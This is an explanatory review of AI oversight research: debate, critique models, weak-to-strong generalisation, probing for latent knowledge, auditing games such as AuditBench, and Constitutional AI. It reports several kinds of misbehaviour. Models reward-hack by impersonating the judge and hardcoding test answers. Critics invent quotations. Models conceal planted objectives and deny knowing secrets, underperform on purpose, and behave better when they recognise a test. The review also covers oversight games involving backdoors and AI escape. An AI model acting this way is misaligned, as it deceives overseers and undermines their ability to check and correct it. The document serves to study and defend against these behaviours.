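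Experimenters can grade a judge's verdicts only if someone knows the right answers, which is a problem when the questions are meant to be too hard for people. The usual solution, called sandwiching, is to choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without consulting the experts, and the experimenters then compare the results with the answers the experts would have given.

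Bowman and colleagues set out this design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) and tested it on two hard question-answering tasks. Participants simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant before answering. They did better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it.

Many later experimenters have replaced the human judges with weaker language models, which are much cheaper. They put the judge at a disadvantage by either hiding a text the AI debaters can read, or choosing a less capable judge and showing it everything. They compare debate with two alternatives. In direct answering, the judge answers without help. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, so the judge's only help comes from the system it is judging. They often use consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF.

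### Summaries of whole books

A person judging a summary of a novel would normally have to read the novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a way to avoid this. Christiano and Leike managed their team.

A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. Labellers compared these summaries, and the researchers trained the model on their choices with ordinary RLHF. The model then summarised about ten of its summaries at a time, and labellers judged the results against those summaries instead of the longer original text. Repeating this step produced summaries of books hundreds of thousands of words long. Asking labellers to read the books would have cost over 50 times as much per judgement.

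The model's summaries were as good as human-written ones for about 5% of books. They often left out important details or missed the wider context. A version of the model trained only to imitate people wrote summaries of Barack Obama's memoir, and the best-rated one spends two of its eight sentences on a woman named Laura who has cancer and never mentions his election.

Labellers at the upper levels could not notice that the model had left out an event lower down unless they traced the summary back to the text. The program also split each book by length alone, so the experiment shows that people can supervise work in pieces when the pieces are obvious, but it gives no evidence about splitting up a research question. Current models can read an entire novel at once and no longer need the method to summarize it, but a judge who has not read the book still has trouble checking the summary.

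### Written critiques

A simpler kind of help is a written critique of the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in short summaries that covered one aspect of a passage. Labellers who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who worked alone. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

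The labellers also did less of the searching themselves. For every 100 flaws that unaided labellers found, assisted labellers found about 150, of which roughly 100 came from the model and 50 from their own reading.

Larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, but they were also better at criticising their own work, as advocates of assisted judging would hope. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could detect that a summary was flawed with how well they could name the flaw. They found no clear sign that naming flaws was catching up with detecting them as models grew, and concluded that larger models could still detect flaws they did not describe. This is a small, measured example of the latent knowledge that ARC worried about.

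Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train models to critique code. OpenAI called these models CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring language model mistakes, people preferred the critics' comments to human reviewers' 63% of the time. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that labellers had rated "flawless".

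The critic models sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer false ones. By 2024, people were contributing to this task mainly by filtering out the model's false reports. This is useful as long as they can tell real bugs from invented ones, which becomes harder as the code gets more difficult.

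### Why the early debate results disagreed

Debate adds an opponent and sometimes a chance to reply. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people judge one- or two-turn debates on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and found that the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar advantage with language models as debaters, and also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

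Later that year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters randomly assigned which answer the consultant argued for. But in their review of earlier work, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone when nothing was hidden from the judge.

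When the judge can't read the story, a debater can help a great deal just by quoting the right sentence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than evaluating it. Hiding the text still imitates some real problems fairly well, such as supervising a model that has read a codebase its supervisor has no time to read. Experiments with hidden text are less informative about supervising a model whose reasoning is too difficult for the judge to follow.

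**What debate is compared with.** In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that the AI judge in one earlier study believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. Suppose each question has two possible answers. If experimenters choose the consultant's side at random, this judge will be right in

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 50\%$$

of cases. If the consultant can argue for the answer it believes, and is right 80% of the time, the same judge will be right in

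$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

of cases. A debate that brought the judge to 70% would look 20 points better than the first kind of consultancy and 4 points worse than the second. Forcing the consultant to defend a random answer makes it a weak competitor, and a developer using RLHF would not normally do that.

Parrish's debates were short, and Michael's 2023 study found that debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Michael therefore trained language models to win debates. They also trained a judge whose confidence matched how often it was right, to correct judges' excessive trust in consultants. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, while no form of consultancy showed a significant trend of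 this kind. The judge could read the story only through the debaters' quotations, so the experiment did not show whether training debaters would help a judge that could already see everything.

### Doing without a better judge

A rival approach allows for the judge's mistakes and relies on the stronger model to generalise past them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues, including Leike and Sutskever, trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. A strong model may already represent the intended concept from pretraining, so training on imperfect labels might bring out that concept and not the errors.

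Researchers often measure success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

The student is the strong model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct ones. If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered $(72-60)/(80-60)$, or 0.6, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

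The approach worked much better on standard language-processing tasks than on training reward models for ChatGPT. This is a serious weakness because a replacement for human judgement in RLHF would have to supply this kind of reward. A good score on familiar data is also not enough to show that the approach works. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines how reward models trained by weak supervisors perform when the preferences they must predict differ from those in training.

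*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical reasons for caution. It proves bounds on the student's errors that depend mainly on the weak supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and on the training objective. A student that trains too long on weak labels starts to fit their mistakes, which makes it resemble ARC's human simulator.

Better judging and better generalisation can also work together. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revises. A weak critic may notice something useful in an answer it could neither produce nor grade. The comments improved the stronger model's performance on reasoning and alignment benchmarks, both when it used them to revise its answers and when researchers trained it on the results.

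### When a critic helps

Experiments from 2026 have largely superseded the earlier debate studies because their models are far more capable and more of their judges can see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on competitive programming and on the logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The stronger model proposed an answer, another copy of it acted as a critic and chose whether to agree or disagree, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, they also tested a consultant, which argued for its own answer.

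Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
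| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they studied only five pairs. They suggest that developers measure both the critic's advantage and whether the judge tests its claims before relying on debate. The result for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when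 the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. The judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. For labelling answers, debate therefore seems to add little beyond the single critique that OpenAI was already testing in 2022.

The critic helped mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the earlier example of 100 answers with 10 correct, if the judge accepted 40% of the wrong answers instead of 50%, the share of accepted answers that were wrong would fall from 82% to 78%. On questions that the model usually gets wrong, most of the training signal would still be faulty.

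Carro and colleagues returned to human judges, with 507 participants across five experiments. The participants chose between two statements about unfamiliar technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. By design, about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

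People's accuracy therefore rose from below chance to slightly above it. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related claims the debaters had not discussed, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0). Combining several people's answers by weighted vote looked more promising, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Both models knew most of the answers beforehand, so they had less to gain than the human judges did. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When panels of similar models discussed a question, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in panels of different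 models.

### Training against a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. During training, a judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may fail once a model learns to exploit it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the judgements that people supply in RLHF. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better.

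The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic who argued against the solution and earned the share of the reward that the solver lost. A third model, trained on the correct answers, provided an upper bound for comparison.

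The baseline model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of its gains.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% for the ceiling. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap to the ceiling, measured from the baseline model rather than the weak judge. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer who doesn't have the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

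They also trained debate at a quarter of the usual learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver, so slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. The difference in behaviour is harder to explain this way, because the solver with a critic did not start using impersonation even late in training.

The critic could hack the judge too. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. They think debate training leads to a hacked judge by default, unless developers restrict the players in some way. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed the solver had misread the question. Allowing the solver a rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness, although the solver then used capital letters and accusations. In a similar experiment by Lennie Wells and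 colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Having the judge compare two solutions, as labellers do in RLHF, led to faster reward hacking than showing it one. The judge chose between the two partly on grounds other than correctness.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear gain. But Kenton and colleagues did no better than their baseline when the critic stayed fixed during training, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside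 the solver.

The two results may be compatible. Choosing the best of a few dozen answers puts much less pressure on a fixed critic than a full training run does, which gives the solver thousands of chances to find what the critic overlooks. Arcadia's main tests covered only 28 questions, and the group says a trained critic might start to matter once solvers learn to exploit an untrained one.

### How wide a gap a judge can bridge

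In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind the model it oversees. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other to enforce it. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%.

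At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate of oversight was 13.5% in Mafia, a game of finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% in detecting backdoors in code and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, but a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time, so oversight added almost no benefit there.

These figures already allow for several rounds of oversight, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Smaller steps make each round easier, but every round has to succeed. Engels and colleagues also found that stronger models became better at judging debates but not at misleading judges, while in the backdoor game greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers instructed them to be deceptive, so the exact percentages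 matter less than the differences between tasks.

Elasky's results on logic puzzles are more hopeful. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5%, and debate still improved its verdicts by 14 points. But a judge can test a proposed rule against the puzzle's examples, so checking an answer is far easier than finding one. In the mathematics experiment, where judges had less of this advantage, the gap between the judge and the stronger model was small. The judge could solve 67% of the problems by itself, and debate training brought the stronger model to 75%.

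A judge far weaker than the model might be unable to follow even one step of the argument, and might not notice. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and solver had similar training, so a person overseeing a superhuman system could be fooled in quite different ways. The experiments also rely on critics that try to win, so they do not show what happens if two capable debaters cooperate against the judge, or if a model deliberately does badly while researchers are testing it. Kenton and colleagues did instruct their models to mislead the judge, and training for reward overrode the instruction. But they call this a mild test compared with learned misaligned behaviour.

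All these studies score the judge against answers the experimenters already know. Developers most need scalable oversight for questions without known answers, such as whether a research plan is sound or whether a new model is safe to release. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but false arguments may be much harder to detect on such questions than in mathematics.

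## Whether internals reveal what behaviour hides

Assisted judges work mainly from what a model writes, while interpretability researchers hope to learn more from its internal activity. But a developer can also question a model, trick it or search its training data, so studying the internals is worthwhile only if it reveals something true that these easier methods miss. Researchers call a method "black-box" if it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" if it reads or changes the model's internal activity.

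### A search for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for what a model represents as true without relying on its answers or on human labels, since either could be wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

They give the model each yes–no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and record its internal activity. They subtract the average activity for each version, so that the words "yes" and "no" do not give the versions away. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activity, then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "yes" and $p^-$ for "no". Training minimises

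$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The loss's first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for each gives 0.25. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 also gives 0.05, so the loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

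Across ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% on five models. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on the right labels reached 83.7%. (A sixth model had already trained on most of the questions, so the averages leave it out.)

In a second test, more relevant to dishonesty, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, which led the model UnifiedQA to make more mistakes. Its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so this result depends largely on UnifiedQA, which was copying errors rather than concealing anything.

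A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth. For example, a probe has zero loss on every question if it gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. The same construction works for any yes–no property of the question.

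The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so the researchers at Google DeepMind also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the researchers added to each prompt that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random, and the probes predicted her opinion.

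*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the problem by noting that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, their wording, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues admit that their probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, rather than Alice's belief. They still expect better methods to have trouble distinguishing the truth from a person's beliefs, because a model that predicts internet text needs to represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. This is close to ARC's worry about a reporter that outputs what a person would conclude.

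Probes trained on correct labels worked well in the same experiments, so the internals did contain the information. But people supervising a superhuman system would lack correct labels for the questions that matter most.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

People can label easy questions, though, and a probe trained on those might also work on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. These models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for instance, they accepted totals whose first digit was one too high, such as 25 + 31 = 66.

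The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on easy questions scored 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

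CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on easy questions but only 15% when trained on all questions, even though its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabelled hard questions. Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to say.

Mallen and colleagues also built a simple detector that measured how far the model's activity was from its usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's examples. This is an early, small-scale success for the kind of anomaly detection that ARC proposed.

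These models kept knowledge that their answers contradicted, and a probe needing little compute could read it. Anyone who knew about the names could also get the right answer by writing "Alice" in the prompt, so the experiment does not show that reading a model beats questioning it. A probe would be more useful to an auditor who did not know what triggered the errors. Researchers have since tried other ways to read a model's internals, including using another model to describe its activity in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona into the model itself, so that the persona can draw on the same internal states.

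### Auditing games

In 2025 Sam Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic, including Leike and Olah, trained a model to pursue reward in ways its developers did not intend and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of auditors, not all of whom had access to the model's internals, then tried to discover the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

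That is a good result for auditing, but it supports interpretability less than it may seem to. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that interpretability as a whole was therefore somewhat less important. In a separate game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. This shows a limit of questioning models, but not that a white-box method would have done better.

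Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared the two kinds of method directly. They trained three sorts of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

- **A secret word.** Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a word such as "gold" but never said it.
- **The user's gender.** The same base model gave advice suited to a man or a woman, and claimed not to know which the user was.
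- **A coded instruction.** Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text, without revealing what it said.

A smaller language model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. In the baseline, it saw only a prompt and the model's reply. Adding words or features read from the model's internals usually helped, but adding the same kind of information from the original model, which had not been trained on the secret, mostly did not. This indicates that the trained model's internals carried information about the secret.

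The best black-box technique, prefilling, worked better. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This revealed the gender or the instruction more than 90% of the time. Almost nothing worked on direct questions about the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box methods did less well here because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no information about the secret. White-box methods should therefore work best while a model is acting on what it hides, but an auditor first has to find such a moment.

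### AuditBench

*AuditBench* extends the comparison to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates each model and then makes ten predictions. It succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour.

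With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second model to write varied prompts for the agent. Success rose to 58.0% when the audited model continued plain text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% with prefilling.

The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They planted each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They then taught the model not to confess by having it imitate evasive answers and, in some cases, also by penalising confessions.

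| Planted with | Trained to hide it by | Average change in success from five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

Black-box tools also had trouble with the hardest models, which the researchers had trained with both conversations and penalties. On those models, no black-box or white-box tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

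Some cases favour examining a model's internals. In one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, an agent using ordinary chat found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features, raised this to 8, because features about regulation led the agent to ask about AI policy. But prefilling with varied prompts found it in 15. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which soon led the agent to the hidden behaviour.

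A tool can also find evidence that the agent then fails to use. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent, Haiku 4.5, then asked general questions about coding. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well Haiku 4.5 uses its tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the evidence better.

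Marks helped supervise both this study and the one on secret knowledge, which Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, co-authored. Researchers so invested in interpretability had no obvious reason to favour black-box methods, which makes their results more credible.

### A model that recognises a test

When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its system card, the report on capabilities and risks that a developer publishes with a model, it used evidence from the model's internals. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so the score could no longer show whether it would behave as well elsewhere.

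Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to reduce a model's recognition of tests. To make a steering vector, researchers record a model's activity on two contrasting sets of prompts and take the average difference, which they can then add to the model's activity or subtract from it. When Lindsey's team subtracted the vector for recognising tests, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases.

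This is the best practical example so far of internals changing a developer's view of a model it was about to release. The model's behaviour alone had looked reassuring, and the intervention gave good reason to distrust it. A developer could also write more realistic tests, but that takes longer and becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests.

However, some of the 8% could come from the steering itself, which can distort a model as well as reveal what it hides. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and giving the agent this tool cut its success from 35.5% to 22.3%. To rule out this kind of damage, researchers can check whether pushing the model's internal activity equally far in random directions causes the same misbehaviour. Even then, 8% would be a rate on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and ordinary users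 might see much less.

### DeepMind changes course

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet to argue for simpler methods. Researchers can use a steering vector without understanding how the model recognises a test, and in this case it worked better than more complex techniques.

His team had reached this view partly through its own failures. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They had hoped that a detector built from a few understandable features would work better on unfamiliar prompts, but detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's activity and need much less compute. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

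Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple baselines could do about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that probes built on autoencoders did not consistently beat other probes under difficult conditions, and that better reconstruction of a network's activity may not make an autoencoder more useful.

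A linear probe also reads a network's internals, so these findings count against one method of reading internals more than against the whole approach. Marks instead counts a probe as a baseline without interpretability if nobody uses it to understand the model, and when such a baseline wins, interpretability in general is less necessary.

Marks nonetheless thought DeepMind had chosen a poor test of autoencoders, because even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce a detector that generalises better than an ordinary probe. The detector's failure would then be little evidence that the list was bad. This seems right about the single experiment, but a member of DeepMind's team replied that the team had changed its mind for several reasons. Attempts to make models forget specific knowledge had also failed, the autoencoders missed features, and their few successes seemed "pretty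 niche and contrived".

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the team's new approach, which no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. Researchers choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem on which success would be evidence of progress towards safe AI. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop more complex methods only if those fail. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

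### The case for full understanding

Researchers who still want to explain whole networks object to how the pragmatists measure success. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability takes a lot of work that black-box methods avoid, so judging methods by immediate results favours those that beat the baseline over those that produce understanding. Other critics add that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics, and that requiring every project to produce practical results within ten years would have ruled out much of the best science.

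Simple methods also depend on knowing what to look for. Lindsey's team could build a steering vector because it already suspected the model recognised tests. A probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples of harmful intent. A complete account of a network would in principle reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

The critics also expect black-box methods to get worse as models become better at concealment. One participant in the discussion of DeepMind's results, who agreed with much of the team's case, gave this as a reason to continue with interpretability. The prediction is plausible, but *AuditBench* does not support it so far. Its white-box tools helped most with the models that were easiest to audit and became a hindrance once researchers trained the models harder against confessing. Defenders of full understanding can correctly reply that these tools were crude, but their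 case then depends on tools nobody has built.

Marks thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He places more hope in cases where developers know what they are worried about but cannot collect data that isolates it. One of his examples is a model that, like ARC's human simulator, tells people what they already believe.

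Marks's group had tried using interpretability to fix a classifier that wrongly relied on people's gender. They identified the features related to gender and removed them, without using data labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that the method will work on harder ones. He still believes that interpretability could solve problems of this kind when almost nothing else could.

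### Why planted secrets may mislead

Nearly all of this evidence comes from secrets that researchers planted, usually through brief extra training on a narrow subject. Such training changes a small and unusually readable part of a network's activity, according to earlier work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in a draft of their study, where they had trained models to hide a word or a gender using little other data. White-box methods looked unrealistically good at finding the word. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the advantage disappeared.

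Planted secrets may also be too easy for black-box methods to find. The models learn to hide them when writing as the assistant, so an auditor can uncover them by having the models write as the user. A model that had learned to deceive over a long period of reinforcement learning might deceive in every role, and its aims might be spread more widely through the network. Researchers do not know whether this would hinder black-box or white-box methods more.

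A fairer test would use a problem that arose in ordinary training and was later confirmed by other means. For example, OpenAI could give auditors the GPT-4o update that it withdrew because it flattered users, along with several versions without that fault, and not say which was which. The auditors would have to be people or models with no knowledge of the episode.

Versions of a model without the fault matter because a real auditor does not know whether there is a fault to find. *AuditBench* does not penalise false alarms. At the best tool's success rate, 100 runs would produce 1,000 predictions and 58 successes. A company could not investigate hundreds of false leads for every model it trains.

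A fair comparison would also need equal effort on both kinds of method. In *AuditBench*, having the model continue plain text was no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write its own prompts, but it was the best tool when a second model wrote them. That change added about 23 points, much more than the average gain from white-box tools, even on the easiest models. Similar effort to make the white-box tools easier for the agent to use might narrow the gap.

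Outside auditors generally get only black-box access to a model before its release, so they could not run the white-box half of this test or check a developer's claims about the model's internals.

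## How oversight and interpretability returned to training

Developers with full access to a model can use AI judges or readings of the model's internals to train it as well as audit it. Anthropic published a method for training an assistant with AI judges in 2022, OpenAI adopted a related method for its reasoning models, and interpretability researchers have since begun to use their tools in training. Most of this work keeps the structure of RLHF but changes where the scores come from.

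### Constitutional AI

RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and work out what behavior they reward overall. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced the human labels about harm with 16 short principles in plain English.

The first stage began with an assistant trained through RLHF only to be helpful, so it readily answered harmful requests. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers gave the assistant a principle and asked it to criticise its answer. It replied that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then asked it to rewrite the answer, and it advised against the plan. They did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, picking a principle at random each time, and trained a pretrained model to imitate the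 rewritten answers. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on helpful answers to ordinary questions.

The second stage is RLHF, except that a model makes the harmlessness comparisons. The new model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model uses one of the principles to pick the less harmful answer. A reward model learns from these choices and from human choices about helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual. Google DeepMind later combined this method, called RLAIF, with debate.

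The feedback model could also reason step by step before choosing, but this pushed its stated confidence in each choice close to 100%, and the trained assistant's responses became extreme. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the stated confidence to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% trains the reward model towards a score gap of $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, compared with about 0.4 for a label of 60%. With the drift penalty from the first example ($\beta = 0.1$), the best policy would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by about $10^{20}$ for the 99% label and 58 for the 60% label.

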